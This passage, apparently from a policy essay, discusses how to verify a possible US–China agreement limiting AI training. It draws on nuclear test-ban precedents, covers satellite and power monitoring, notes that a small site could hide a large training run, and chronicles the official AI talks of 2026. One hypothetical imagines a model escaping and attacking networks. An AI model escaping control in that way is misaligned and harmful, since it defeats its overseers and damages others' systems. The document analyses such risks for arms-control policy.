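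| What governments do | Expected years to adoption |
|---|---|
| No research, talks continue | 11 |
| Research for five years, talks continue | 8 |
| Research for five years, no agreement until it ends | 11 |

Research saves three years if governments remain free to sign agreements while it is under way. If they use the research as a reason not to sign, it saves no time, and a programme that overran by two years would be worse than no research. A funder can reduce this risk by saying publicly which agreements governments could already check, and by presenting new tools as a way to replace inspectors later.

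Standards of proof can also rise as the instruments improve. In 1974 the Nixon administration accepted estimates within a factor of two. By 1986 the Reagan administration presented a factor of 1.3 as the standard. The definition of "factor of two" also became stricter, from 90 per cent of estimates falling within the range in 1974 to 95 per cent later.

More sensitive instruments can create new reasons for doubt. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. If a seismic network's detection threshold falls by one unit, it can detect explosions about 20 times smaller, according to the formula for the main Soviet test site. But it also records about ten times as many earthquakes, and somebody has to show that none of them was a bomb. A more sensitive power meter in a data centre would likewise detect more small, unusual computing jobs for the operator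 to explain.

Daley expects these problems to make one another worse in AI. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents at home use that uncertainty to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. He warns that some demands will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", while others will expose real defects, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them apart.

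His remedy is for the parties to agree, before anyone sees the test results, on how large a hidden training run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Testers would disclose who pays them, publish their margins of error where they can, and let others repeat the work. A panel that all the parties trust would handle the sensitive parts. None of this would stop a determined opponent, but an official who wanted a stricter standard would have to explain what had changed since the parties agreed on the old one.

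The third danger is that one side's research improves its spying more than it helps an agreement. Suppose American analysts learn to recognise a training run from satellite images and partial power data. They can then watch Chinese data centres without a treaty, so the United States has less to gain from signing one. China would also have more to fear from granting any access, because the same analysts could learn more from that access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the amount of monitoring that China can safely accept falls. If that amount had been only just enough for an agreement, better analysis would make the agreement impossible. Publishing such methods would at least let Chinese engineers see what their data centres reveal, though it would also help anyone trying to hide a training run.

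### What a state can check without asking

Monitoring a country from outside can also make agreements much easier to reach, because it doesn't require that country's permission. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests for fourteen years without ratifying it, partly because each could monitor the other from outside. When they first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they relied on their own satellites and other national technical means to check compliance. They promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or hide missiles from it. A government gives up far less by making that promise than by admitting inspectors.

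An AI agreement could include a similar promise. Satellites can detect a large data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, and governments could agree not to bury or disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also follow shipments of chips and listen to informants. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to support such monitoring by the United States and China, so that neither has to depend on reports from an international body.

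Outside monitoring works best when an agreement limits something visible. Missile silos are easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. A data centre is just as easy to see, but its operator can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without any change visible by satellite.

Satellites could also miss a site because it is small, even if it held nearly 10,000 H100s. At half their rated speed, that many chips could carry out 10²⁴ operations, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in a little over two days. Negotiators could instead choose a limit that is easier to check by satellite, such as a cap on the number of very large data centres, much as the 150-kiloton limit suited distant seismometers. Checking such a cap would require little consent, but the cap would allow much AI development that a stricter agreement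 would stop.

National technical means can reduce what a rival has to permit. They can find most large sites, though checking what those sites do still takes taps and inspectors. They can also give inspectors a reason to visit an undeclared building, but they can't replace the visit.

### Official US–China talks as of December 2026

The United States and China held the first session of their official AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

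Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed both ideas at the White House later that month. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The statements ChinaTechNews quotes are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

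On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in Shenzhen on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week after his remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

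Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same summit, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

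Neither government has said publicly that these talks covered verification. Officials may have raised it in private, but nothing the two sides have announced depends on it. A government can exchange testing methods and answer a hotline without letting anyone into a data centre. The military pledge would be extremely hard to verify, since an inspector would have to establish that a person rather than a program had made a decision. Each government can accept such a pledge because it probably wants to keep control of its own weapons anyway.

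On this evidence, politics is currently the bigger obstacle. The American government rejects global rules, and neither government has publicly proposed a limit on AI that would need verification. Shih and colleagues suggest that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate, but their paper is unofficial, and no official has publicly adopted the idea.

Trade policy may also make the engineering harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is still the best NVIDIA chip China can buy under licence, but Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering very few because China is building up its own supply. If that continues, verification tools that work only on NVIDIA hardware would cover a shrinking share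 of the chips that would need checking under a treaty.

The incident channel could be where the two governments first want a verification tool. If Beijing warned that a Chinese model had escaped and was attacking American networks by accident, Washington would have to decide whether to believe it. Tamper-evident records from the data centre where the model had been running would help, provided the two sides had agreed beforehand how to read them.
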